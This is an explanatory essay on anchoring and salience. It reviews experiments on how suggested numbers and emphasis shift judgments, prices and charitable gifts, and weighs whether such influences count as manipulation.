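# Anchoring and salience: are suggested numbers and selective emphasis a form of manipulation?

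## What anchoring and salience are, and why they are hard to classify

Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgments to move towards a number they have just seen. Salience is how strongly an item draws attention compared with the items around it. Psychologists and economists have studied both for decades, mostly as sources of error in judgment and choice. Philosophers and lawyers worry instead that a charity, a shop or a government can use either to change what people choose without saying anything false, and people disagree about whether that is manipulation.

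Three everyday cases show why anchoring and salience are hard to classify. A charity's online donation form opens with €50 filled in, which a donor can change to €5 or €500. A coat's price tag in a shop shows €60 below a crossed-out €80, which the shop really did charge until last week. A retailer's website compares the price, processor, weight and battery life of two laptops in a table. The figures are all correct, but the designer has set the battery row in bold on a coloured background.

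These cases are hard to classify because everything said in them is true and people keep all their options. The donor can still give nothing, the shopper can leave the coat on the rack, and the laptop buyer can read the other three rows. If the shop had never charged €80, the tag would be a lie and there would be little to discuss.

### The basic terms

An anchor is a number that a person sees before making a judgment and that shifts the judgment towards it. The classic demonstration is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of subjects to get a number between 0 and 100, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 among subjects who got a 10 and 45 among those who got a 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did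 not reduce the effect.

A number from a wheel is an arbitrary anchor, meaning it carries no information about the right answer, whether or not the audience knows this. The usual measure of an anchor's strength is the anchoring index, which is the gap between estimates after a high and a low anchor, divided by the gap between the anchors. For the wheel, this gives (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors.

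The numbers on the donation form and the price tag are less clearly arbitrary. The €80 on the price tag is a reference price, which a seller shows beside the selling price for comparison, and the shopper can learn something from it about what the shop thought it could get for the coat. The €50 on the donation form may reflect what other donors give, or only what the charity would like to receive. Someone who takes a hint from either number is not obviously making a mistake, as they would be with a number from a wheel of fortune.

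An attribute is one feature of an option, such as its price, quality or risk. Salience determines which attributes people notice first. In *Salience*, a review of the economic research, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2022) call a stimulus salient when it attracts attention "bottom up", meaning automatically and involuntarily, as a red jacket does among black tuxedos. Top-down attention, by contrast, follows a goal, as when someone hunts for car keys in a messy drawer. Three things make a stimulus salient: contrast with its surroundings, surprise compared with what the person remembers, and prominence, which includes the way somebody has displayed it. The bold battery row in the laptop table is salient because it is prominent. On this theory, it gains weight in the buyer's decision and the plain rows lose some.

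Anchoring and salience can also work together. Bordalo and colleagues list misleading sales among the pricing strategies that attention to surprising prices can explain. So the tag on the coat may both give shoppers a high number to judge from and draw their attention to how far the current price falls below it.

Choice architecture is the way options are laid out, ordered and described to the person choosing. In the chapter *Choice Architecture*, Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2012) define a choice architect as anyone who organises the context in which other people decide, and say that most choice architects do not realise they are one. Their main example is the director of a school cafeteria, who finds that children eat more of whatever is at eye level or at the ends of the line. Another example, very similar to the laptop table, is a restaurant's menu designer, who may print the most profitable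 dishes in bold, or the ones about to spoil.

A nudge is a change in choice architecture that predictably shifts choices without removing options or changing their costs much. The prefilled €50, the crossed-out €80 and the bold row all fit this definition. It doesn't depend on motive, so both a shop seeking profit and a health ministry can nudge, although many writers reserve the word for attempts to help the person choosing.

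The boundary of what counts as a nudge is unclear. Hansen (2016), in *The Definition of Nudge and Libertarian Paternalism*, asks what objective difference there is between a 5-cent charge on plastic bags, which Sunstein counts as a nudge, and a 5-dollar one. Hansen also points out that the original definition includes plain factual information, which leaves it unclear what was new about nudging. His own definition covers only influences that work by making use of people's cognitive limits, biases, routines and habits. Under this definition, whether the €80 tag on the coat is a nudge depends on how the shopper responds to it. The tag informs shoppers if they treat the price as evidence of quality, and nudges them if it merely raises their sense of a fair price. Both may happen in the same shopper, which makes the tag hard to classify.

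### Anchors and defaults

The €50 prefilled on the donation form is both an anchor and a default, while the €80 on the tag is only an anchor. A default is an option that takes effect unless the person changes it. If the form instead had the text "suggested gift: €50" beside an empty box, the number would be an anchor but not a default. A default can also involve no number, as when a newsletter box is already ticked.

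If the €50 acts as an anchor, gifts should move towards it, so a donor who had €20 in mind might give €30 or €40. If it acts as a default, gifts should cluster at exactly €50. Altmann, Falk and colleagues (2014), in *Defaults and Donations*, ran this comparison on betterplace.org, Germany's largest online donation platform. Over eleven months and roughly 680,000 visits to donation pages, they randomly filled the amount field with €10, €20, €50 or zero. Visitors who saw a zero had to enter a figure themselves. The €50 was a high request, since three quarters of earlier gifts on the platform had been €50 or less.

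When the donation form was prefilled with €50, the share of donors giving exactly €50 rose by 6.5 percentage points, from about 12 per cent. Gifts close to €50 did not become more common. Altmann and colleagues concluded that donors mostly do not treat the prefilled amount as an anchor. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because donors like round sums, and someone who would otherwise have given €30 might well respond to an anchor by giving exactly €50. Still, laboratory findings about anchors cannot safely be applied directly to a prefilled form.

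The form also works somewhat differently from the best-known defaults. In some pension plans and organ donor registers, a person who does nothing ends up with the default. Altmann and his co-authors call this a "default rule". By contrast, a donor has to find the project, enter payment details and press a button, so the €50 is only a "default option" within a decision the donor is already making. Procrastination therefore explains little here. The researchers think it more likely that some donors pay limited attention to the figure or read it as a recommendation.

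### Is it manipulative, and is it wrong?

When judging such cases, it is easy to confuse whether an influence is manipulative with whether it is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) calls these the identification question and the evaluation question, and illustrates the difference with an interrogator who plays on a captured terrorist's feelings to learn where a bomb is hidden. Most people would call this manipulation, and most would also think it justified.

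Few philosophers therefore define manipulation as wrongful influence. More commonly, they hold that there is a presumption against it, which special circumstances can cancel (as with a feint in sport) or stronger reasons can outweigh. When the presumption is outweighed, they call the act "pro tanto wrong", meaning that something counts against it even if it is right on balance. So someone could think that the €50 manipulates donors to a famine appeal and that the charity should use it anyway. Someone could also object to the shop's tag without thinking it manipulates anyone, for instance because it gives honest competitors a reason to copy it.

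Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, would drop the word "manipulation" from the classification. She objects to a scheme from medical ethics that recognizes rational persuasion and coercion and calls everything in between manipulation. Under that scheme, a professor who offers extra credit for attending a lecture is manipulating the class, which is not how people ordinarily use the word. She instead divides the middle ground into influence that bypasses reasoning, where she puts framing and defaults, and influence that counters it, such as social pressure or playing on desires. Neither label settles whether the influence is permissible. To judge that, she considers whether options become harder to take, whether people know that someone is influencing them and how, what they would think of it if they knew, and what they can expect from the person doing it. For example,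 a donor may expect less neutrality from a charity than a patient expects from a surgeon.

### Three candidate classifications

One could classify the three cases as deception, which means intentionally causing a false belief. A speaker can do this with true statements, because listeners assume the speaker is being cooperative and infer more than the literal meaning. Philosophers of language call this extra content an implicature. A shopper may infer from the tag that the coat is a bargain, and a donor may infer that people normally give €50.

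Another possible objection to these influences is that they bypass reasoning. On this view, the number or the bold type shifts the choice through a process the person does not notice or control, so their own weighing of the reasons affects the choice less. It matters little whether they also end up with a false belief.

The remaining candidate is unavoidable presentation. A table has to put some row at the top, a cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, and a surgeon has to mention either the 90 per cent survival rate or the 10 per cent death rate first. The argument is that if every layout influences people, choosing one on purpose is not especially wrong. It is less clear how far this applies to the three cases, since the charity could have left the field empty and the shop could have printed one price.

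These are proposals about particular practices. Behind them stand general theories of what manipulation is, and three recur in the philosophical literature:

- The bypass account holds that influence is manipulative when it goes around the target's reasoning.
- The trickery account holds that influence is manipulative when it leads the target into a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention.
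- The pressure account holds that influence can be manipulative by making refusal costly, short of coercion.

The trickery account covers more than deception. A highlighted row that causes no false belief could still count as manipulation if it gets the buyer to dwell on something that matters little to the choice. The pressure account was developed to explain nagging, guilt trips and emotional blackmail, and most of its defenders say it describes only some manipulation. It seems at first to have little to do with a price tag, but it may be more relevant to the donation form, where a donor has to delete the charity's €50 before entering €5.

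### Why the cases resist sorting

Lies and threats are easy to classify. A lie introduces a falsehood into someone's deliberation, a threat attaches a penalty to one of their options, and either gives the person a clear complaint. Plain information also seems easy to classify at first, because it gives the listener a relevant fact and leaves them to weigh it.

The three cases resemble both lying and giving plain information. Like a liar, the charity or the shop may choose its number for its effect on the reader, which may have little to do with the merits of the cause or the coat. But as with plain information, what the person reads is true and may be relevant. Experiments on defaults also show this mixture. Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2025) found that defaults carry information, and carry more when the interests of the person setting the default are closer to those of the person deciding.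 They also found that people are more likely to follow a default than equally informative advice, so information explains only part of a default's influence.

Emphasis is also hard to classify. In the abstract of *Manipulation, salience, and nudges*, Noggle (2018) distinguishes unobjectionable nudges, which merely improve the information a person has, from nudges that influence decisions without doing so. The bold battery row adds no fact to the table, but it may make a fact easier to find and use, which is the purpose of good information design. True information can also leave people worse off when it draws their attention away from other information. Bordalo and colleagues describe a salesman who truthfully tells a customer that smartphones break, and then sells the customer overpriced insurance.

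Even the supposedly clear end of the scale is not that clear. Nutrition labels contain only facts, but printing them on the packet may lead shoppers to choose by health rather than taste. Graphic pictures of the damage done by smoking can move people without telling them anything new, and so can a good suit at a job interview. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses both examples to show that an influence can be non-rational without being obviously manipulative. If the suit is acceptable but the insurance salesman's conduct is not, we cannot condemn the €50 just because it did not work by giving reasons, or defend it just because every word was true.

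## How an arbitrary number moves a judgment

Psychologists have disagreed for fifty years about how anchors work, and the answer determines whether the €50 on the donation form gives donors a reason or influences them in some other way. Many of their experiments use arbitrary anchors, which make the results easier to interpret. An arbitrary number contains no information, so it isn't a good reason for anything. If it changes people's judgments, either they have mistaken it for information or something other than reasoning is influencing them.

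The classic case is the wheel of fortune experiment in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty*, which had an anchoring index of about 0.36. The subjects watched the wheel spin, so they had every reason to think the number was random. The experimenters also told them to reach their estimate by moving up or down from that number. Without that instruction, people who merely happened to see the number 65 might not start from it.

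The anchoring index varies a good deal between questions. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, cite Jacowitz and Kahneman's question about the length of the Mississippi. People who first considered 70 miles gave a median estimate of 300, and those who first considered 2,000 miles gave 1,500. The medians differed by 1,200 miles and the anchors by 1,930, which gives an index of about 0.62. The river is about 2,320 miles long, so the high-anchor group's median was much closer to the truth. Whether anchoring makes estimates worse therefore depends on the number people are given.

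### From estimates to prices

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tested whether an arbitrary number could change what people would pay. They showed 55 MBA students six products, including two wines, a box of chocolates and a cordless keyboard, with an average shop price of about $70. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay for it.

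Some of these answers led to real purchases. When a purchase depended on a student's stated maximum, a random draw set the price, and the student bought at that price if their maximum was high enough. Under this rule, nobody gains by misstating what a product is worth to them. Even so, students in the top fifth of social security numbers offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. For the cheaper wine, the averages were about $28 and $9. If the digits were spread evenly, the two groups' anchors were about $80 apart, which gives a rough index of 0.5 for the keyboard and between 0.14 and 0.32 for the other five products.

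The students' rankings were much more stable than their prices. More than 95 per cent valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the rare wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and his co-authors call this combination "coherent arbitrariness" and suggest that it arises because people have only a range of acceptable prices. Suppose someone would pay anything from $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one. Asked whether they would pay $25 for the ordinary bottle, they might say yes almost arbitrarily. To be consistent, they must then value the ordinary wine at $25 or more, and the rare one even higher. If this is right, the students had no specific price in mind for the anchor to push them away from.

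Later attempts to repeat the experiment gave mixed results. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) tested students in a UCLA laboratory, using similar products and numbers drawn by a computer. (WTP, willingness to pay, is the most a buyer would give, and WTA, willingness to accept, is the least a seller would take.) Among 79 sellers, the correlations between the number and the stated price ran from −0.11 to 0.21 across six products, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the study by Ariely and colleagues. Only one of the six was statistically significant. Among 78 buyers, the correlations were all close to zero, and there was no effect when the item for sale was a lottery.

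Yoon and colleagues then tried to find out why the results of the two experiments differed so much. They tested 392 undergraduates, comparing social security digits with computer-drawn numbers, classrooms with laboratories, and different cover stories. They found clear anchoring, with a strength near the middle of the earlier range, but none of the differences in procedure explained the gap. So an arbitrary number can change what people will pay for ordinary goods, but the $16 and $56 figures are not reliable estimates of how much.

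### Adjustment that stops too early

Tversky and Kahneman argued that anchoring happens because people start from the anchor and don't adjust far enough. They supported this with an experiment in which nobody suggested a number. High-school students had five seconds to estimate a product written on the blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, while the correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers, ran out of time and extrapolated too little, with the descending group starting from a higher partial product.

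The psychologists Epley and Gilovich later spelled out the stopping rule. A person who finds the starting number implausible adjusts it in steps and stops at the first plausible value. Someone who thinks African countries could plausibly make up between 25 and 45 per cent of the United Nations will stop at 45 when starting from 65 and at 25 when starting from 10, without reaching the middle of that range.

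Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, turned this into a formula:

adjustment after time *t* = (number of steps completed by *t*) × (size of a step)

In this model, a person adjusts their estimate away from the anchor in steps, at regular intervals, until they stop. Someone who starts at an anchor of 65 and moves down five points a second reaches 55 after two seconds and 45 after four. The model therefore predicts that time pressure strengthens anchoring, because a person who has to answer sooner will have moved less far from the anchor.

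Röseler and his co-authors tested whether time pressure affects anchoring in four preregistered experiments with 898 participants in total. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the true length was above or below some figure. Half of them had only two minutes for thirty rivers. Anchoring was very strong. Estimates after high and low hints differed by about 1,570 km for rivers of the same average length. The gap was 1,629 km under time pressure and 1,507 km without it, a difference well within chance. In another experiment, 368 people answered classic anchoring questions, such as the top speed of a house cat, some with only seven seconds per answer. The anchors had a large effect, and the time limit did not change it. Across all four experiments, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02, with a 95 per cent confidence interval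 from −0.045 to 0.086.

This is good evidence against the simple version of the model, but it doesn't rule it out. People in a hurry might adjust faster instead of stopping sooner, and the length of a step was never part of the theory. Röseler and colleagues think people may adjust back and forth, away from the anchor and then part of the way back, in which case extra time need not take them further from it.

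### Selective accessibility and scale distortion

In 1997, Strack and Mussweiler proposed another explanation, based on memory. When people are asked whether the African share is above or below 65 per cent, they briefly consider whether it might be about 65. They look for facts that fit, perhaps the number of African countries they can name or the many that became independent in the 1960s. These facts are still fresh in their minds when people make their own estimates, so the estimates are high. A low number would have brought other facts to mind, such as the size of Asia and Latin America. Psychologists call this selective accessibility. The suggested number biases which facts people recall, even if all those facts are true.

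The idea is plausible and was for years the leading account of anchors that an experimenter supplies. But Harris and colleagues reported in 2019 that they could not replicate one of its key results, and Röseler and colleagues now regard the account as falsified. It also implies that the "higher or lower" question should strengthen the effect, because the question starts the search for fitting facts. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021), in *Anchoring in Economics*, checked this across 53 studies of what people will pay or accept. The average correlation between anchor and price was 0.28 in studies that used the standard question and 0.25 in studies that did not, a difference that was not significant. This matters for the coat and the donation form because neither asks anyone whether €80 or €50 is too high.

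Frederick and Mochon suggested in 2012 that an anchor may distort the scale on which people answer without changing what they believe. Suppose two people both think that African countries make up a sizeable minority of the United Nations. One has just been thinking about 10 per cent. Compared with that, 25 per cent seems fairly large, so they choose it to express "a sizeable minority". The other has been thinking about 65 per cent, which makes 25 seem tiny, so they say 45.

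If so, anchoring should shrink or vanish when people answer in some other form. Two of the experiments by Röseler and colleagues weakly support this. When 290 people marked distances between cities on a line instead of typing a number, the effect reversed, and raising the anchor by 100 km lowered their estimates by about 56 km. When 60 people chose between two possible answers to a counting task, no anchoring appeared. But neither experiment is a clean test of scale distortion, because the line had kilometre labels at its ends, the two answers were numbers, and the second experiment was small. They do show that anchoring depends heavily on asking people to produce a number.

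Scale distortion can cost people money even though it doesn't lead them to believe anything false. A donor who wants to give "a decent amount" may write €40 instead of €25 because €50 was in view, and so give €15 more without any change of opinion.

### The number as a hint

The remaining explanation is that people treat the anchor as evidence. In ordinary conversation, people assume that a speaker mentions things for a reason. If a colleague asks whether a flat costs more or less than €400,000, you can sensibly assume that €400,000 isn't absurd, and someone who knows little about flats should move their estimate towards it. On this account, subjects treat an experimenter's number the same way, as shoppers do with a price tag.

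The simplest way to formalise this is as a weighted average:

new estimate = (1 − *w*) × prior estimate + *w* × anchor

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1. It should be larger the less sure the person is of their own estimate, and smaller the more loosely they think the number tracks the truth. If both kinds of uncertainty follow a bell curve, with standard deviations *s* for the person's own estimate and *a* for the anchor, the right weight is:

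*w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *a*²)

Suppose a shopper would have guessed that the coat is worth €50, give or take €20. She sees the crossed-out €80 and treats it as a sign of the coat's value, give or take €40. Then *w* is 400/(400 + 1,600), or 0.2, and her new estimate is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 80 = €56. If she trusted the shop's old price as much as her own judgment, *w* would be 0.5 and she would say €65. If she instead watched someone roll dice to get the 80, the number would carry no information about the coat's value, so *a* would be infinitely large, *w* would be zero, and she should stay at €50. If she still said €54, inference could not explain the extra €4.

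On this model, the anchoring index equals the weight *w* if two groups have the same prior estimate and give the anchor the same weight. Their new estimates then differ by *w* times the gap between the anchors, and dividing by that gap leaves *w*. Tversky and Kahneman's subjects answered as if they had started from about 34 per cent and given the wheel a weight of 0.36. People who recognised that the wheel's number was arbitrary should have given it no weight, so both groups should have answered about 34 per cent.

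Social security digits are a less clear case. Yoon and colleagues report that 34 per cent of subjects in one earlier experiment, and 15 per cent in another, said they had considered the digits informative. If a third of Ariely's students had taken their digits entirely at face value and the rest had ignored them, the average index would have been about 0.33. That would account for the effect on five of the six products, but not the keyboard. Nobody would sensibly give such a number full weight, so inference probably doesn't explain the whole effect. But one can't attribute the whole effect to a number that everybody knew was meaningless, either.

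The separation is even harder with the shop's tag, because nobody can say exactly how much weight a sensible shopper should give an old price, or therefore how much of a shift from €50 to €60 is too much. The right weight is clearly zero only when people know that a number is random.

### When people know that the number is random

Economists at the University of Amsterdam tested anchoring with 316 students and a bottle of wine. Each student rolled a ten-sided die twice in front of the experimenter to get a price between €0 and €9.90, said whether they would sell the bottle at that price, and then stated the lowest price they would take. Because the students had rolled the number themselves, they had little reason to think it was related to the wine's value. Students in the top fifth of rolls asked for €6.74 on average, and students in the bottom fifth asked for €6.29. The difference was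 not statistically significant, and the anchoring index was only about 0.06.

The same economists pooled their results with those of 18 earlier studies of anchoring on prices. The anchor had a sizeable effect when subjects could have taken it as informative, but almost none when they clearly could not. The economists concluded that anchoring on prices happens mostly because people mistake an uninformative number for an informative one. If so, anchoring works through a false belief about the number, which makes it much closer to deception than the usual talk of bias suggests.

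However, this conclusion rests on few experiments. Only the Amsterdam study and those of Fudenberg and colleagues were classed as having clearly random anchors. Yoon and colleagues found anchoring even with computer-drawn numbers, but the Amsterdam economists classed those numbers as doubtful because the instructions had not ruled out some link with the real price. This is a judgment about what subjects might have thought, and others could reasonably disagree.

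*Anchoring on valuations and perceived informativeness* (Ioannidis, 2023) reports an online experiment that varied how much people were told about how the anchor had been chosen. The anchor had a stronger effect when people were told more. On a pure inference account, in which anchors work because people think the number means something, more information should have weakened the effect by leaving less room to think so. Perhaps a longer explanation makes people pay more attention to the number, or makes it seem more important than it is.

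The wheel of fortune moved estimates by 20 points even though it was visibly random. But the subjects were estimating a fact that most people don't know, and they had been told to start from the number. A student who has bought wine before can draw on that experience to price a bottle. The evidence so far suggests that an openly random number has little effect on the prices people put on familiar goods, but can have more effect on guesses about unfamiliar facts.

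### How large the effect is

The largest survey of the evidence is *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, in which Schley and Weingarten combined 2,601 effect sizes. On average, people who saw a high anchor gave answers 0.825 standard deviations higher than people who saw a low one (a measure known as Hedges' *g*). If answers follow a bell curve, a typical person in the high group gives a higher answer than about 80 per cent of the low group. This is a large effect by the standards of psychology, and it remained large when Schley and Weingarten corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

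Results vary widely around the average, and Schley and Weingarten estimate that about 94 per cent of this variation reflects real differences between studies, not chance. The effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number, when it was a different kind of quantity from the answer (such as a weight before a question about a price), or when people saw it only incidentally. It was also smaller when researchers took steps to counteract it.

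An anchor seems to need some apparent connection with the question, as a crossed-out price has, contrary to the popular idea that any nearby number will influence people. Researchers have tested incidental numbers, which lack that connection, by checking whether people would pay more for a meal at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust*, a 2021 blog post from Replication Index, argues that such effects do not hold up, unlike the well-supported finding that people guess a higher price for a BMW after reading what the world's most expensive car costs. The post also cites a meta-analysis and new experiments by David Shanks and colleagues, who reached the same conclusion about incidental anchoring.

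For prices, Li and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.27 between the anchor and what people would pay or accept, so the anchor accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in stated prices. Newer studies tended to report smaller effects than older ones. The correlation was 0.21 for random anchors, 0.28 for fixed numbers given without an explanation, and 0.42 for anchors with some relevance to the product, such as the price another person had paid. One would expect this ordering if people treat anchors as hints. Random anchors still had some effect, but that category includes social security numbers, which some people find informative.

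Comparisons between studies can mislead, since studies with relevant anchors may differ in other ways. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* avoids this problem by varying such features within one preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants. Less informative anchors again had weaker effects, and so did anchors on subjects that people felt they knew more about. Giving people something else to think about made anchoring stronger. The results fitted adjustment better than selective accessibility, and also fitted the idea that people rely more on an anchor when their own judgment is noisy. Some form of adjustment therefore remains plausible, even though Röseler and colleagues found no trace of the simple version that depends on time.

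The evidence on whether financial incentives reduce anchoring is more mixed, but they do not reliably prevent it. Paying people to be accurate had little or no effect in the metastudy, and Li and colleagues found no clear effect of incentives on anchoring in prices. Schley and Weingarten, however, found weaker anchoring in studies with incentives.

Studies also disagree about extreme numbers. In the metastudy, more extreme anchors had larger effects, but Yoon and colleagues found that price anchors work best within the range people would actually pay. These findings may be compatible. If most shoppers value a coat at between €40 and €100, raising the anchor from €60 to €95 moves it past many of their valuations, while raising it from €500 to €5,000 moves it past none. A shop or charity that wants to influence people therefore has some reason to choose a believable number. Whether such a number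 raises what a charity collects is a question for field experiments on giving.

### What each mechanism would mean for the classification

If people treat a number as a hint, the main question is whether the hint is honest. The €50 informs donors if most people give that much, but misleads them if they take it for the usual gift when it is only what the charity would like. Adjustment and selective accessibility raise a different worry, because the person thinks about the answer but somebody else has chosen where the thinking starts or which facts come to mind. Scale distortion is the hardest to avoid, because any number on a form or price tag gives people something to compare other numbers with. More than one of these mechanisms may affect the same donor.

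| Mechanism | What the number changes | Classification it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | What people believe the number tells them | Deception if the number lacks that meaning, plain information if it has it |
| Insufficient adjustment | Where people start and when they stop | Bypassing reasoning, at least in part |
| Selective accessibility | Which facts come to mind | Bypassing reasoning, or trickery through a faulty pattern of attention |
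| Scale distortion | How people express an unchanged opinion in numbers | Unavoidable presentation, or bypassing reasoning where the answer is a payment |

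## Suggested donation amounts

On betterplace.org, the amount already filled in on the donation form changed how much many people gave but had little effect on what the charities received. Altmann and colleagues tested €10, €20 and €50, which were the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of earlier gifts on the platform, so all three were believable sums. A fourth group, used for comparison, saw a zero because the website's software could not leave the field blank, and got an error message if they tried to pay without changing it. The zero might itself have pulled gifts down slightly. The roughly 680,000 visits produced 22,792 donations worth €1.17 million, with a median gift of €20.

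In every group with a prefilled amount, that amount was the most common gift. The share of donors giving exactly the prefilled amount rose by 6.4 percentage points at €10, 10.2 at €20 and 6.5 at €50. But the average donation per visitor, including the great majority who gave nothing, was €1.69 with the zero, €1.70 with €10, €1.68 with €20 and €1.77 with €50. These differences are well within what chance could produce.

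The total stayed about the same because the prefilled amount led some donors to give more and others to give less. When the form showed €20, the share of donors giving less than €20 fell by 6.0 percentage points, and the share giving more than €20 fell by 4.2.

At €50 there were fewer large gifts to pull down, so one might expect the total to rise. But fewer people gave: 3.23 per cent of visitors, compared with 3.35 per cent in the zero group, or about 200 fewer donations. The two effects combine like this:

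average per visitor = share of visitors who give × average gift of those who give

Showing €50 instead of zero lowered the first factor by about 4 per cent and raised the second by about 9 per cent, from €50.29 to €54.59. The net gain of about 5 per cent is too small to distinguish from chance, even in an experiment of this size. The data therefore do not rule out a modest gain from a high default. Altmann and colleagues see the lack of a detectable change in the total as another reason to doubt that the prefilled amount works as an anchor, since a higher anchor should raise gifts on average.

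The same donors behaved differently when the platform asked for money for itself. A menu beside the amount field let them add a percentage of their gift to support betterplace.org, and the researchers randomly preset it to 5, 10 or 15 per cent. When the preset was 15 per cent, around 30 per cent of donors added exactly that, but almost nobody chose 15 per cent when the preset was lower. The platform's income from add-ons was about 80 per cent higher with the 15 per cent default than with the 5 per cent default, and gifts to the charities were no lower.

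The add-on default raised money because almost no donors would otherwise have added more than the preset percentage. At most 6 per cent in any group went above it. The default also put few people off, as the share adding nothing rose only from 43 per cent at the lowest default to about 46 per cent at the higher two. People may also pay less attention to a side decision, or have no view about it. A donor may arrive meaning to give €30 to a school, but few arrive with a figure in mind for a website's running costs. Among donors who saw a positive amount in both fields, 29 per cent changed the gift and kept the add-on, while only 10 per cent changed the add-on and kept the gift.

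### Whether people give, and how much

Suggesting an amount brought in more donors in a phone campaign studied in *Toward an Understanding of why Suggestions Work in Charitable Fundraising* (Edwards and List, 2013). Student callers from the University of Wisconsin–Stevens Point rang 9,487 recent graduates. They suggested no amount to one group and $20 to another. They asked a third group for an amount based on graduation year, such as $20.03 for the class of 2003, and explained the figure. They asked the last group for similarly odd amounts without an explanation. Asking for $20 increased the share who pledged by nearly half, but the average pledge fell, mainly because far fewer people offered more than $20.

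In Munich, Adena, Huck and Rasul tested much larger sums. The Bavarian State Opera wrote to 19,500 ticket buyers asking them to donate to a music project for disadvantaged children. Some letters suggested €100, some suggested €200, and others suggested no amount. According to J-PAL's *The Use of Nonbinding Contribution Suggestions for a Charitable Fundraising Scheme*, the share of donors giving exactly €100 rose from 18 to 54 per cent when the letter suggested it. When the suggestion was higher, fewer people gave, but their gifts were larger.

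| What people saw or heard | Share who gave or pledged | Average gift or pledge | Average per person asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website: field set to zero | 3.35% | €50.29 | €1.69 |
| Website: €50 prefilled | 3.23% | €54.59 | €1.77 |
| Phone: no amount | 3.01% | $23.92 | $0.72 |
| Phone: $20 | 4.47% | $19.35 | $0.86 |
| Opera letter: no amount | 3.1% | €71.40 | €2.2 |
| Opera letter: €100 | 2.8% | €88.17 | €2.5 |
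| Opera letter: €200 | 2.3% | €102.40 | €2.4 |

None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant across everyone in the experiment, although the phone result comes close when Edwards and List exclude a few unusually large pledges. The results differ mostly because the $20 suggestion was below the average unprompted pledge, while both of the opera's suggestions were above the average unprompted gift.

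*The Heterogeneous Impact of Changes in Default Gift Amounts on Fundraising* (Athey, Byambadalai and colleagues, 2024) found the same trade-off in a much larger experiment, with more than 400,000 PayPal users. The list of suggested donations included $75, which was rarely used. Replacing it with $200 raised more money, and replacing it with $10 brought in more donors. So a suggestion can raise the total, at least when it is one of several and donors can easily pick another.

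Raising suggested amounts can also lose a charity donors without bringing in larger gifts. In *Round Giving*, Reiley and Samek (2019) raised all the suggested amounts by 20 to 40 per cent in letters to more than 10,000 members of a public television station. About 15 per cent fewer people gave, and the average gift barely changed. In another test they changed a single suggestion from $100 to $95, and the number of gifts of $90 or more fell by over 30 per cent. They attribute this to donors' preference for round numbers and the small effort of writing in their own amount. A donor who would happily have ticked $100 may not want to give $95 or bother to write in $100.

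Charities may be able to exploit this taste for round numbers. Bovens (2018), in *Behavioural Public Policies and Charitable Giving*, describes an Oxfam homepage that offered three amounts and a box for any other. Bovens thinks people take the middle amount because the highest seems meant for someone richer and the lowest looks stingy. Sometimes only the lowest was an unfamiliar, non-round number, which would probably make it even less attractive if Reiley and Samek are right about round numbers.

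Customers who may pay whatever they like for a product face a similar choice. Jung, Perfecto and Nelson (2016), in *Anchoring in payment*, ran sixteen field studies of such sales with 21,997 people. They found that the difference in effect between two anchors depends much more on how many people's payments lie between them than on the difference in money. This supports the idea from the coat example that pushing an anchor beyond what people would pay adds little, so the charity with the €50 form has little to gain from showing €500. Low anchors had more influence than high ones. Earlier research suggested that several factors should strengthen anchoring, such as a very precise number or a statement about what others pay, but these made no difference to real payments.

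### What a suggested sum tells the donor

Edwards and List built a model of what a suggestion could change in a donor's mind. A donor divides a fixed income between a gift and their own spending, and gets satisfaction from three sources besides that spending: the good that all gifts do together, the pleasure of giving (economists call it "warm glow"), and how the gift compares with what others do or approve of. Leaving out some detail, the model is:

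utility = altruism(own spending, all gifts, quality of the charity) + warm glow(own gift) + norms(own gift, what others do or approve of)

The donor keeps giving until one more euro given would add as much utility as one more euro kept. A suggestion does not change the donor's income, so it can change the gift only by changing what the donor believes about the charity, other donors or what people approve of. The exception would be a purely psychological effect such as anchoring, which Edwards and List do not rule out.

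Suppose first that the donor takes the €50 as information about what others give. In the altruism part of the model, this should usually reduce the gift, because a cause that already has plenty of money needs the donor's €50 less. But generous gifts by others may also suggest that the charity is good, or make a small gift look out of place. Edwards and List report that listeners phoning a radio station to donate gave 12 per cent more on average when they heard about another donor's very large gift. A bare number on a form doesn't state what others gave, and people who read it that way may be wrong. On betterplace.org, the median gift was €20 and the prefilled amount was assigned at random, so a visitor who took that amount for a typical gift was right if it was €20 and mistaken if it was €50.

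A charity could instead use the number to tell donors what it needs. According to Altmann and colleagues, the opera's letter openly stated that €100 would let one child take part and €200 would let two. A donor can weigh that as a reason and ask the opera whether it is true. But the opera experiment therefore tested more than the number, and some of its effect may have come from the thought of helping one child or two.

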